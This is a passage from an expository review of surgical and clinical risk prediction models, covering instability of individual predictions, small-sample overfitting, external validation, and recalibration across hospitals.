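Each patient then has one original prediction and at least 200 alternatives. The average absolute difference between the original and the alternatives is called the mean absolute prediction error, although it doesn't measure error against the patient's true risk, which is unknown. If a team takes a shortcut in step 3, such as choosing its predictors once and only re-estimating their weights, the model will look more stable than it is.

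Riley and Collins tried the procedure on the records of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven predictors, built on all the records, had an average gap of about 0.3 percentage points. The same model built on 300 patients, of whom 21 died, had an average gap of 3 points. Most of these patients were at low risk, where predictions can't vary much, so the average understates the gap for patients at higher risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, the alternative models' predictions ranged from 10% to 80%.

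Predictions for individual patients can be unstable even when a model is built on the recommended minimum sample size, because that minimum doesn't target their stability. For this problem, a lasso model built on the minimum of 752 patients still gave patients with a predicted risk of 40% a range of about 20% to 60%. In a separate simulation with one real predictor and ten useless ones, the minimum was 385 patients. Even with 5,000, the predictions for a person whose true risk was 50% varied by about 10 percentage points either way.

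A wide range matters more when the decision threshold falls inside it. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a study from outside surgery, gives the example of a child with a predicted risk of 20% and a range of 10% to 30%. The high-risk threshold was 8%, so nearly every version of the model would have put this child in the same group. For a surgical patient whose range runs from 10% to 80%, almost any sensible threshold falls inside the range, so different versions of the model could put the patient in different groups.

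### The same 100 women, 59,400 models

The bootstrap varies only the sample. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, also varied the modelling choices. They used records of 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium. They set aside 100 women as a fixed test group and used the other 1,022 to generate an artificial population of 100,000, so that they could draw training samples of any size.

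Their preferred model was a logistic regression that estimates the probability of cancer from six predictors, including age, the size of the tumour and a blood marker called CA125. The usual formula gave a minimum of 359 patients, so a training sample of 400 was above that minimum. They built the model on 100 different samples of 400 women, then on 100 of 2,000 and 100 of 10,000.

They then varied how the model was built (33 ways, including random forests and XGBoost), how measurements were defined or missing data handled (six ways), and which hospital the training patients came from (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). This gave 594 combinations. With 100 samples for each, they had 59,400 models per training size, all of which predicted the risk of the same 100 women.

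For each woman, the researchers calculated a 95% range, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of her predicted risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about recommending surgery, using a risk threshold of 10%.

| What varied | Training patients | Average AUROC | Average 95% range of one woman's risk | Models that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
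| Sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Sample only | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 400 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 11% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

Small training samples clearly make predictions less reliable for individual patients, and the AUROC barely reflects this. When models differed only in their training sample, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 patients cut the average range of a patient's predictions from 22 percentage points to 4, while the AUROC rose by only 0.01. Some patients fared worse than the average. With 400 training patients, 49% of the models put one woman on one side of the threshold and 51% put her on the other, so her recommendation was close to a coin toss.

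But training on more patients solves only part of the problem. When methods, data and hospitals also varied, a training sample 25 times as large reduced disagreement only from 12% to 11%. A very large dataset lets a team estimate its chosen model precisely, but it doesn't show whether another team would have chosen a different method or measured the tumours differently. A confidence interval from a single study leaves out this variation, so it can make the results look more certain than they are.

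The 11% may overstate how much competent teams would disagree, since a careful statistician would probably avoid some of the 33 methods. Cancer was also common in this group (37%), which widens the ranges. But every model used the same six predictors, and real teams would also disagree about which predictors to use. Ovarian tumours are unusually easy to classify, and predictions of complications or pain relief, which have lower AUROCs, could well be less certain.

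Barreñada and colleagues think such models may still be useful. Two models can bring the same benefit across a population while recommending opposite treatments for the same woman, and following either may be better than using no model. This is a sound argument for a health service, but it is less comforting to the woman herself. Barreñada and colleagues advise clinicians to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss her options.

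With 400 training patients, even the benefit to the population was doubtful. The researchers measured it by relative utility, which is net benefit rescaled so that 1 is perfect and a model at or below 0 has no clinical use. When only the sample varied, the median was 0.05 and individual models ranged from −0.61 to 0.49. Part of that spread comes from testing on only 100 women, but a team that drew one of the unlucky samples would have built a harmful model despite using a sound method.

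### Effective sample size

A range of predicted risks is awkward to explain to a patient. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) convert the range into an effective sample size, which is the number of similar patients on whom a prediction is effectively based.

Imagine that a doctor had no model and simply looked up N earlier patients with the same characteristics, then counted how many had the outcome. If the true risk is p, the variance of that proportion is p(1 − p)/N. The effective sample size is the N at which this simple count would be exactly as uncertain as the model's prediction:

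effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

The variance comes from the bootstrap. The heart attack patient's predicted risk of 40% has a range of 20% to 60%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 0.24/0.0104, or about 23. The team trained its model on 752 patients, but the prediction for this patient is about as reliable as a count of outcomes in 23 people like him. If the range of 10% to 80% in the 300-patient model is also a 95% range, the effective sample size for that prediction is about 8.

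Thomassen and colleagues used the same heart attack data to compare five methods, each trained on 23,034 American patients and tested on patients from other countries. All five had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83. The median effective sample size was 2,532 for logistic regression, 1,930 for elastic net (related to the lasso), 353 for XGBoost, 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest. Even with logistic regression, one patient's prediction was based on the equivalent of only 12 people.

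The gap between 2,532 and 4 shouldn't be used to rank the models. The team used the random forest's default settings, which may have hurt its performance. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression assumes that a predictor shifts the log-odds in a set way, so data on 60-year-olds also help to estimate the risk of an 80-year-old. A forest relies much more on data from similar patients. If the regression's assumption is wrong, its prediction can be very stable but still wrong, and the effective sample size won't reveal the error.

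A hospital that adopts a model usually has no access to the development data, so it can't run the bootstrap for a new patient. The proposed solution is for developers to save the 200 or so bootstrap models and supply them with the main one. The software could then show a patient that a prediction is effectively based on, say, 40 people of similar age and disease stage, or withhold the prediction when that number is too low. Barreñada and colleagues give 10 as an example of a minimum. Under that rule, the random forest would have given no prediction for more than three quarters of the patients.

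### Results that are too good

Small studies often report excellent results. *Machine learning-based prediction of proximal junctional pathology after adult spinal deformity surgery* (Patel, Nischal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of a complication of long spinal fusions in which the spine bends forward just above the top of the metalwork. In serious cases, a vertebra breaks or the screws fail. Some of the models had AUROCs close to 1, which the reviewers call biologically implausible and a strong sign of overfitting.

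One decision tree had an AUROC of 1.00. Its dataset had 112 patients, 22 of whom had the complication. The test set was 30% of the patients, or 33 people, of whom perhaps six or seven would have had the complication. In a test set that small, a model with a true AUROC of 0.75 could score from about 0.52 to 0.98. The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence of how well the tree would predict the complication in new patients.

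Patel and colleagues pooled 22 models with usable test results and found an AUROC of 0.67, which rose to 0.77 when they took only the best model from each study. Teams often try several algorithms on the same few patients and emphasise the best result, which is partly due to luck. At the pooled performance, a patient who starts with a 20% risk of the complication would have a 40.5% risk after a positive prediction and 13.4% after a negative one. These figures are some help in planning follow-up, but neither shows with much certainty whether the patient will have the complication.

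The reviewers also ran a formal test for small-study effects and found none. However, the test could hardly have detected a problem with the models with AUROCs of 1.00, 0.92 and 0.89, because the pooled analysis covered only seven studies and those models came from others. High scores can also have causes other than small samples. The model with 0.92 came from a study of 779 patients and used X-rays taken six weeks after the operation, when the spine may already have started to bend. A surgeon can't use those X-rays to decide whether to operate.

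A Swiss pilot study shows how a promising result can fail under further testing. In *Machine learning-based preoperative analytics for the prediction of anastomotic leakage*, Taha-Mehlitz, Wentzler and colleagues (2024) tried to predict leaks from the join that surgeons make after removing a piece of bowel. A leak can kill, and surgeons who expect one can create a temporary stoma to limit the damage. The team had 1,244 patients, a large number for this kind of study, but only 112 had leaks. With 21 predictors, several of which need more than one parameter, there were at most about five leaks per parameter. The team tested six methods on a random tenth of these patients and then on 198 patients from another hospital.

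| Method | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Lasso regression | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The two methods that performed best where they were developed performed worst at the outside hospital. The neural network detected almost none of the leaks there. Its accuracy was still 90%, but predicting "no leak" for every patient would have been 96% accurate.

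The team attributes the random forest's drop in AUROC to the many differences between the hospitals. Compared with the training data, the outside hospital had a lower leak rate (3.5% against 9.0%) and more patients with no albumin measurement (97% against 31%). But only seven of its 198 patients had a leak. With so few leaks, an AUROC of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.83, so the random forest might not have performed any worse there.

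Artificial patients may also have inflated the scores at the original hospital. The researchers created them by applying random noise to real patients' data, and they describe this step before they describe setting patients aside for testing. If they also worked in that order, near-copies of the test patients could have ended up in the training data. A flexible method such as a neural network would benefit most from that, which would fit the pattern in the table. The researchers call the study a pilot and ask for larger samples from more hospitals, which seems right.

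### Getting more out of the same patients

A team that can't recruit more patients can still reduce instability, most simply by dropping predictors. Riley and Collins built several models on 752 heart attack patients, using seven sensible predictors or those seven plus 20 columns of random numbers. An ordinary regression with all 27 had an average gap of 3.8 percentage points between its original and bootstrap predictions. Using the lasso, which can drop predictors, on the same 27 reduced the gap to 2.9 points, and starting the lasso with only the seven sensible predictors reduced it to 1.9.

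So leaving out the useless predictors beforehand helped more than relying on the lasso to remove them. But a real team doesn't know which ones are useless. It has to decide from earlier research and clinical knowledge, because a selection made from a small dataset is unstable.

The same problem limits penalisation methods, such as the lasso, which shrink weights. Teams also have to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same data, so these methods are least dependable on small datasets, where teams most need them. In the example with 27 predictors, the lasso kept some of the random columns and dropped some of the real predictors, and the selection changed from one bootstrap sample to the next. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the range was still about 10% to 60%.

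Restraining a flexible method can help a lot. A random forest with default settings on the seven predictors had an average gap of 4.7 points, and a patient with a predicted risk of 10% could have received anything from 0 to 50%. Limiting each tree to three levels reduced the gap to 1.9, the same as the lasso. Letting the software search for the best settings was worse than either, because the search adds another choice that depends on the sample. Holding back 300 of the 752 patients to correct the restrained forest's calibration raised its gap from 1.9 to 4.5, mostly because it left fewer patients for training.

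Another option is bagging, in which a team builds a model on each of many bootstrap samples and gives the patient the average prediction. A random forest already does this with trees. However, an average of 200 models is hard to explain to a patient. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead proposes using bootstrapping during training to make predictions more stable while keeping the model interpretable. Stability alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gave every patient the average risk would be almost perfectly stable.

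Another approach is to use a model pretrained for small tables. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. A hospital gives it a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's data, and it returns a probability without further training. The pretraining works rather like a penalty, steering predictions towards patterns common in the artificial datasets. Its developers report that it beats boosted trees on small benchmark datasets.

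TabPFN may well make better use of 300 patients, but it adds no information about the operation, and its predictions still depend on which 300 patients are in the table. Benchmarks also tend to compare methods on accuracy or AUROC, and the ovarian experiment showed that AUROC is a poor guide to one patient's risk. A team can use the bootstrap with TabPFN, as with any other method, to measure this instability before relying on the predictions.

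### Pooling operations and hospitals

A hospital that performs few operations of one kind may perform many related ones, which can be pooled to train a single model. *90-day mortality prediction in elective visceral surgery using machine learning* (Riepe, van de Water and colleagues, 2025) compared a single model for five kinds of abdominal surgery with a separate model for each. The data covered 7,711 operations at two centres, and 309 of the patients died within 90 days. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.84, against a weighted average of 0.82 for the separate models.

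The difference of 0.02, which the researchers present as evidence that pooling helps, is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 for the pooled model and 0.07 for the separate ones. The comparison also favours pooling because the pooled model's AUROC includes pairs of patients who had different operations. The pooled model can therefore score higher by ranking patients according to how dangerous their operations are. A separate model for stomach surgery can't do this, because all its patients had stomach surgery.

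Still, the lower variation is worth having, and the AUROC estimates for the separate models were sometimes very uncertain. The stomach surgery model had the highest AUROC, 0.88, but with a standard deviation of 0.13. The pancreatic surgery model had the lowest, 0.66. The pooled model's overall AUROC of 0.84 doesn't show whether it does better for pancreatic patients in particular, which a patient facing a pancreatic operation would want to know.

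Extra patients can also come from other hospitals. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated a team with some patients from its own hospital and more from elsewhere. The team could use only its own patients, build a model with the outside data and then adjust it to its own patients (recalibration), or train on everyone but give more weight to outside patients who resemble the local ones.

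When the two populations were the same, borrowing data helped most where data were scarce. If the combined data just reached the recommended minimum, borrowing raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 and the calibration slope by 0.24 to 0.40. With four times as much data, the gain in AUROC fell below 0.01. Predictions for individual patients also varied less with borrowing than with local data alone.

Differences between hospitals made the choice of method important. If a predictor had a stronger effect elsewhere, adjusting only the average risk left the slope at about 0.75 to 0.81, so predictions were too extreme. Adjusting the slope as well fixed this on average, but the results varied more from sample to sample, since the adjustment itself relied on the few local patients. Weighting gave the most consistent results across the simulations. It broke down when the outside patients were so different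 that they all received a weight of zero, which left the team with only its own data. (Elayan and colleagues developed the weighting method themselves, so a comparison by another group would be useful.)

### More patients or better data?

In the London epilepsy study, Eriksson and colleagues examined whether more complex models, larger samples or better data would improve predictions. Greater complexity made no difference. They then trained their models on 38 sample sizes, from 20 to 700 children. The AUROC of the logistic regression rose from 0.593 with 20 children to 0.674 with 120, then more slowly to 0.689 with 200, 0.699 with 300 and 0.705 with 400. They extrapolated the curve to 2,000 children and found no substantial further improvement.

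This does not prove that 400 patients are enough. The curve measures the model's performance across all the children, and the ovarian experiment showed that such performance can level off long before individual predictions stabilize. Training on a thousand more children might leave the AUROC at about 0.71 but make each child's predicted chance of becoming seizure-free much more stable. The researchers also acknowledge that the curve beyond 700 is an extrapolation.

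Performance is low even at the plateau. The logistic regression was right 72% of the time, while predicting success for every child would have been right 67% of the time, because that share of the children were free of seizures at one year. In *Machine Learning for Localizing Epileptogenic-Zone in the Temporal Lobe*, a study of 309 epilepsy patients, the models predicted seizure freedom well in the patients used for training but did no better than simple benchmarks in cross-validation.

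The remaining option is better data. Eriksson and colleagues got their best results when they included only predictors that were individually related to the outcome. This agrees with the experiments on useless predictors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The team appears to have chosen the predictors once, using data from all the children, and then cross-validated the model on the same children. The test cases had therefore already influenced the choice of predictors, which makes the selected model look better than it should.

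The London researchers' broader recommendation, which doesn't depend on that result, is that epilepsy centres collect the same routine information in the same way and look for new predictors, such as measurements taken directly from brain scans. Experts often disagree about how to read a scan or a recording of brain activity, and hospitals sort their findings into different categories. When the team applied another group's XGBoost model to the London children, its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 in the original patients. The two groups of children were similar in size, characteristics and the factors that predicted success. The researchers suspect that the hospitals had described their patients in subtly different ways, which a larger sample from either hospital would not have corrected.

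## Do models trained at one hospital work at another?

The London epilepsy team tested another group's model on its own patients, but most surgical models never undergo such a test. *Artificial Intelligence-enabled Decision Support in Surgery* (2023), a review in the *Annals of Surgery*, covers 36 studies of models that predict complications within 90 days of an operation. Twenty-nine stopped at internal validation, five included an external validation, and two tested their models in real time. A shortage of patients can't be the main reason, since 28 of the studies had at least 2,000 patients and the largest had 2.9 million.

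In *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*, Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 studies of machine learning before, during and after surgery. About 13% included external validation, and 63 studies relied on past records from a single hospital.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that external validation is still not routine. Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, found it in 9 of 33 studies of models that predict the course of knee arthritis from scans. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition*, reviewed five American models that predict whether a patient will go home or to a rehabilitation or nursing facility after a knee replacement. Researchers had tested only two of the five on patients from elsewhere.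 Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, say that heart surgery studies do not often report external validation. *Predictive value of multimodal models combining CT body composition and clinical variables* rated three of eight bowel cancer studies at high risk of bias in their analysis, mainly because they had too few events and no external validation.

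These reviews cover different fields, so they can't show a trend over time. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), a review of intensive care models, found that the share of studies with external validation rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

Even these low figures depend on a broad definition of "external". Five of the other knee studies claimed external validation because they had held back data for testing from one site of a large research project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Gillani and colleagues did not count that site as independent because it used the same scanning protocols and quality control as the sites that supplied the development data. Xie and colleagues were more lenient and counted as external a test on later patients from the same registry.

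### Performance in new patients

In the knee studies, the median AUROC across all models was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. For models that predict who will have a knee replaced, it was 0.87 in internal tests and 0.78 in external ones. These models don't predict how the operation turns out, so they are only a partial guide to models that do. The internal and external medians come from different sets of models, and very few of the knee replacement models had an external test, so the gap of 0.09 isn't the drop for a typical model. Individual results varied a lot. One model fell from 0.90 to between 0.65 and 0.69, and another, which predicted a replacement within four years, fell from 0.86 to 0.81. A model for worsening arthritis rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76.

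There are many more examples from intensive care, but they are indirect evidence because the models predict deterioration in all kinds of intensive care patients, not the results of surgery. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared internal and external AUROCs in 82 studies. On average, the AUROC fell by 0.037 at the new hospital (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, which would make an excellent model little better than guessing. In about half of cases, the AUROC fell by more than 0.05.

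Some of that average loss may not be caused by the change of hospital. When a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one with the best internal result. Such results are partly luck, so the same algorithm would tend to score lower on its next test, even with patients from the same hospital.

Training on a very large dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will work well elsewhere either. Xie and colleagues describe a neural network trained on about 171,000 knee replacement patients, whose AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.69 in 4,017 patients from another dataset. The AUROC of a boosting model trained on about 424,000 patients rose from 0.84 to 0.89 in 10,196 patients at a single centre. But its calibration slope there was 1.41, which means that its predictions were too close to the average, a problem that AUROC doesn't detect.

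The most informative surgical study is *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (Nishino, Mase and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 35,702 operations at three Japanese hospitals to predict death, reoperation, prolonged ventilation, dialysis or infection within 30 days. The researchers trained their models on two hospitals and tested them on the third, using each hospital as the test site once. This method is a compromise between internal and external validation.

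The models discriminated almost as well at hospitals left out of training as they did on a random fifth of patients from all three hospitals. At the left-out hospitals, models that used only information from before the operation had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.79. Adding information from the operation and the first six hours afterwards raised this to 0.81 or 0.82.

Calibration was less dependable. For the models with the extra information, the calibration slope across all three hospitals was about 0.88 to 0.90, so the predictions were somewhat too extreme. The calibration intercept, which measures how far the predicted log-odds need to move up or down, was between −0.22 and −0.37. If the team fitted the slope and intercept together, as is common, these numbers imply that patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 24% to 27%. At the smallest hospital, the logistic regression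 instead underestimated risk, and patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 39%.

Nishino and colleagues also trained the models on operations from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on operations at the same hospitals from January 2024 to March 2025. The slopes were between 1.00 and 1.05, which is close to ideal. So the models performed better on later operations at the same hospitals than on operations at a different hospital. All three hospitals belong to the same medical school, and the models would probably perform worse at an unrelated hospital than they did at these.

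Gaba, Blyuss and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in a smaller international study, *Predicting the Unpredictable*. They built the GO SOAR calculator for women having surgery for gynaecological cancer, using data from 1,811 patients at 73 hospitals in 27 countries. They then applied the formulas, unchanged, to 416 new patients at ten hospitals in six countries. The short version of the complications model, a logistic regression with 11 predictors, had an AUROC of 0.70, about the same as in development. It predicted almost exactly the number of complications that occurred (112). Its calibration slope was 0.94, but the 95% interval of 0.66 to 1.23 is wide enough to allow a sizeable error.

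The researchers ran older calculators on the same women. The American NSQIP calculator also had an AUROC of 0.70, but it predicted only 37 complications. POSSUM, an older score based largely on physiological measurements, had an AUROC of 0.66 and predicted 164. The two calculators with an AUROC of 0.70 therefore differed threefold in the number of complications they predicted. Part of that gap may come from how complications are defined. GO SOAR counts every complication, and 78 of the 112 were minor. The NSQIP total of 37 is close to the 34 major complications, so the calculator may have predicted a narrower set of complications fairly well.

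The results for deaths are much weaker, because there were only 24 deaths in the development data and 7 in the validation data. Gaba and colleagues stress that GO SOAR detected more deaths than the other calculators when all were set to give false alarms in about 10% of survivors. It detected four of the seven deaths (57%), and the next best detected three (43%). The paper's conclusion that the calculator is valid "across all resource healthcare settings" goes well beyond its evidence from ten validation hospitals in Britain, Italy, Spain, Greece, Slovenia and Turkey.

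Other models in the same field have also had mixed results. *Predictive Models of Morbidity and Mortality in Gynaecological Cancer Surgery* describes a scoring chart for severe complications of ovarian cancer surgery. Its AUROC was 0.71 in development and 0.715 in an independent test, where its calibration was slightly worse. In the same review, the NSQIP calculator's AUROC for major complications ranged from 0.50 to 0.64.

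### The SORG model for spinal metastases

One external validation can't show how much a model's performance varies from hospital to hospital. Most surgical models have had only one, but researchers have tested the SORG model many times. The Skeletal Oncology Research Group published this model in 2019. It estimates the chance that a patient whose cancer has spread to the spine will be alive after 90 days and after a year. Surgeons generally consider extensive surgery only for patients expected to live at least three months, because recovery takes up so much of that time.

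Most datasets in this field are small. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Outcomes in Spinal Metastasis* (Sanker, Dawer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies with a median size of about 270 patients, and collected ten external tests of the SORG model at both 90 days and one year. The table lists the model's result in its own development data first, followed by six of these tests.

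| Patients | AUROC, 90 days | AUROC, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Development data (cross-validation) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Surgical patients, 2020 test | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Surgical patients, 2021 test | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Taiwanese patients | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Lung cancer patients at two Chinese centres | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Patients who had radiotherapy and no operation | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Patients with further problems from bone metastases | 0.72 | 0.70 |

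Pooling all ten tests gave an AUROC of 0.79 at 90 days and 0.80 at one year, so on average the model lost about 0.04 or 0.05. The prediction intervals matter more to a hospital that is thinking of using it. These give the range in which the result at the next hospital will probably fall, and they ran from 0.65 to 0.88 at 90 days and from 0.62 to 0.91 at one year. After ten external tests, a new hospital still can't tell whether the model will be excellent or mediocre for its own patients. (The review's abstract says that the model consistently scored above 0.84. In the review's own table, only 3 of the 20 results did.)

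Few of these studies reported calibration, but some more recent ones have. *External evaluation of the SORG machine learning algorithm*, by Geiger, Hall and Garneau, reports intercepts of 0.06 and 0.02 in the American Midwest, so the model's predictions were right on average. The predictions were badly off in Japanese surgical patients, for whom *Comparative Evaluation of Prognostic Scoring Systems for Metastatic Spinal Tumors* reports slopes of 0.58 and 0.54, and an intercept of 1.23 for survival at one year. With that intercept, a patient given a 50% chance of surviving the year actually had a chance of about 77%. A surgeon who trusted the lower figure might have withheld a worthwhile operation. The 90-day results are less reliable because only seven patients died in that time.

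*External validation of twelve existing survival prediction models* (2025) compared SORG with eleven other models for spinal metastases, using data from 953 patients referred to one specialist centre between 2016 and 2021. Discrimination was poor to fair, and none of the twelve models was properly calibrated.

The worst result comes from Gijón, Spain. Cabria Fernández, González‐Herráez Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Are the SORG and OPTImodel, Tokuhashi and Tomita Algorithms Still Suitable*, entered the details of 573 patients into the SORG website. Its AUROC for predicting survival was 0.52 at 90 days and 0.51 at one year, no better than guessing. These patients' survival was predictable, because the Tokuhashi score, a points system from 1990 that its author revised in 2005, had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.83 for the same group.

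Cabria Fernández and colleagues suggest that SORG failed because their sample included patients who had surgery and patients who did not, while most earlier tests covered surgical patients only. This could explain a modest drop, but it doesn't easily explain a fall to 0.51, because the model scored 0.85 and 0.87 in patients treated with radiotherapy alone. A mistake in entering or matching the data would produce this kind of result, and the paper gives two different accuracies for SORG at one year, 33% and 59%. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but another team should repeat the test before anyone uses it to judge the model.

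A related SORG model, which predicts survival in patients with metastases in an arm or leg, has a better record. *Comparison of eight modern preoperative scoring systems for survival prediction* tested it and seven other systems on 356 surgical patients in Taiwan. All eight discriminated less well than they had in Western patients, and only the SORG model's AUROC stayed above 0.8.

### Why models fail to transfer

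Overfitting causes some failures, probably including that of the Swiss neural network that predicted bowel leaks. Even a model with no overfitting can perform differently at another hospital.

The simplest cause is a difference in case mix. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 25%, and both figures are exactly right. At the hospital that developed the model, half of the patients are in each group, the complication rate is 15%, and the AUROC is 0.70. A second hospital does more routine surgery, and only 15% of its patients are in the high-risk group. Its complication rate is 8% and the AUROC is 0.67, although every predicted risk is still correct. The AUROC is lower because the patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank. It would be higher at a hospital with a wider range of patients, which may be why the boosting model for discharge did better at its outside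 centre.

Even hospitals in one network can have different patients. The median ages at the three Japanese hospitals were 64, 68 and 58, and anaesthetists rated 16%, 14% and 10% of patients as having severe illness (class III of a standard scale). Overall complication rates were still similar, between 10% and 12%, so a hospital can't assume that a model will work there just because its complication rate matches that of the hospital where the model was trained.

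A second cause is that hospitals record the same facts in different ways. A model based on scans may depend on the scanner and its settings. Nearly all the knee models were trained on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which took them to a research standard that ordinary clinics rarely follow. A hospital also may not run every blood test a model needs. Sanker and colleagues note that missing albumin or lymphocyte results made some spinal models perform worse.

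Outcomes can vary in the same way. Nishino and colleagues counted a patient as having an infection if the patient received antibiotics for at least 72 hours after surgery for any reason other than preventing infection. This is a sensible way to find infections in electronic records, but a hospital whose surgeons prescribe longer courses will appear to have more infections even if its patients are no sicker. Infection was the most common outcome in that study, affecting 3,473 of the 3,884 patients with any complication.

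Local practice affects some outcomes even more directly. Whether a patient goes home after a knee replacement depends on the patient's health and on what the hospital's staff usually arrange. In the studies that Xie and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who did not go home ranged from 9% to 47%. Gillani and colleagues point out that whether a patient has a knee replaced at all depends partly on insurance and access to care. A model trained on such outcomes learns patterns that reflect the local health system as well as patients' biology, and the patterns that reflect the health system may not hold at another hospital.

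Surgical practice also differs between hospitals in ways that change what a predictor means. One of the predictors was fluid balance during surgery (fluid given minus fluid lost), which had a median of 1,050 mL at the largest Japanese hospital and 785 mL at the second largest. A balance of 1,000 mL may be a sign of a difficult operation at a hospital that gives little fluid, but may be ordinary at one that gives more.

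Finally, the hospital that developed a model changes over time. Magouliotis and colleagues explain that any fixed model drifts out of calibration as surgery improves and the mix of patients shifts, and that heart surgery scores now tend to overestimate the risk for low-risk patients. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons in the United States periodically re-estimates its models for this reason. But EuroSCORE II, a standard score for the risk of death in heart surgery developed from more than 22,000 patients in 43 countries, substantially underestimates deaths after emergency surgery for a tear in the aorta. Surgeons have developed separate scores for these operations.

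Machine learning does not protect against drift. In an analysis of more than 220,000 heart operations, boosting and random forest models had an AUROC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, but were no better calibrated. Drift can also be fast. In one discharge study, the share of patients who did not go home after a knee replacement fell from 16% in the development data to 9% in the later patients used for testing. The AUROC did not reveal this change, as it rose slightly from 0.71 to 0.73.

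Models don't always become less accurate over a few years, though. *Temporal validation of the SORG 90-Day and 1-Year machine learning algorithms* (2025) found that the spinal model still performed well in more recent patients, even though treatment of the disease had improved. But it suggests updating the model with newer patients and accounting separately for each type of original cancer.

### Recalibrating a model

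When a model ranks patients well but gives the wrong risks, a hospital can often correct it without training a new one. Suppose a hospital with a complication rate of 15% develops a model, and a hospital with a rate of 8% adopts it. The model gives a patient at the second hospital a risk of 30%.

Assume that patients who have complications look alike at both hospitals, as far as the predictors go, and that patients without complications do too. The second hospital just has fewer of the first kind. In that case, the correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same factor, the odds of a complication at the new hospital divided by the odds at the old one:

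factor = (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.087 / 0.176 ≈ 0.49

A risk of 30% means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the factor gives 0.21, and converting back gives a risk of 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. If the hospital reserves an intensive care bed for every patient with a risk of 20% or more, it would reserve one for this patient under the original prediction but not under the corrected one. The same is true for every patient with an original prediction between 20% and about 34%.

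In a logistic regression, this correction lowers the constant term b₀ by 0.71 and leaves the other weights alone. The AUROC stays the same.

The formula is correct only if its assumption holds. In the case-mix example above, the second hospital also had a complication rate of 8%, but the original predictions there were already right. Applying the factor would have changed a correct risk of 25% to an incorrect 14%. To tell the two situations apart, a hospital has to compare its complication rate with the average predicted risk for its own patients. In the case-mix example, both would be 8%. If the formula's assumption held, the model's predictions would average about 14%, well above the observed 8%.

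Hospitals usually estimate the correction from their own patients' predictions and outcomes rather than from the two complication rates. They fit a new constant term and keep the rest of the model fixed. With enough data, the constant term shifts by about zero in the case-mix example and −0.71 in the other.

The formula needs a precise estimate of the second hospital's complication rate, which takes a lot of data. Suppose the hospital has records of 300 patients, 24 of whom (8%) had a complication. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 11%. With those limits, the formula would turn the 30% prediction into anything from 11% to 23%, so the patient could still be on either side of the 20% threshold. With 3,000 patients and the same complication rate, the range would narrow to between 16% and 19%, and the decision would be clear because the whole range is below the threshold.

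Predictions that are too extreme or too cautious need a second correction, which multiplies the log-odds by the calibration slope. The SORG model would have needed this correction in Japan, where its slope was 0.54 at one year. The second correction made the results less consistent in the simulations by Elayan and colleagues.

Recalibration can't restore lost discrimination. If a model ranks patients no better than chance, as SORG did in Gijón, the best possible recalibration gives everyone roughly the average risk. Recalibration also can't fix an error that affects only some patients, such as those with a missing blood test. The hospital would then have to re-estimate some of the model's weights or add predictors, which brings back the sample size problem.

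Several of the studies above recommend recalibration. Nishino and colleagues say that their models need it at each hospital before use, and the comparison of twelve spinal models advises recalibrating with recent patients. Recalibration produces new risk estimates that nobody has tested yet, so a hospital should check them on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate the model.

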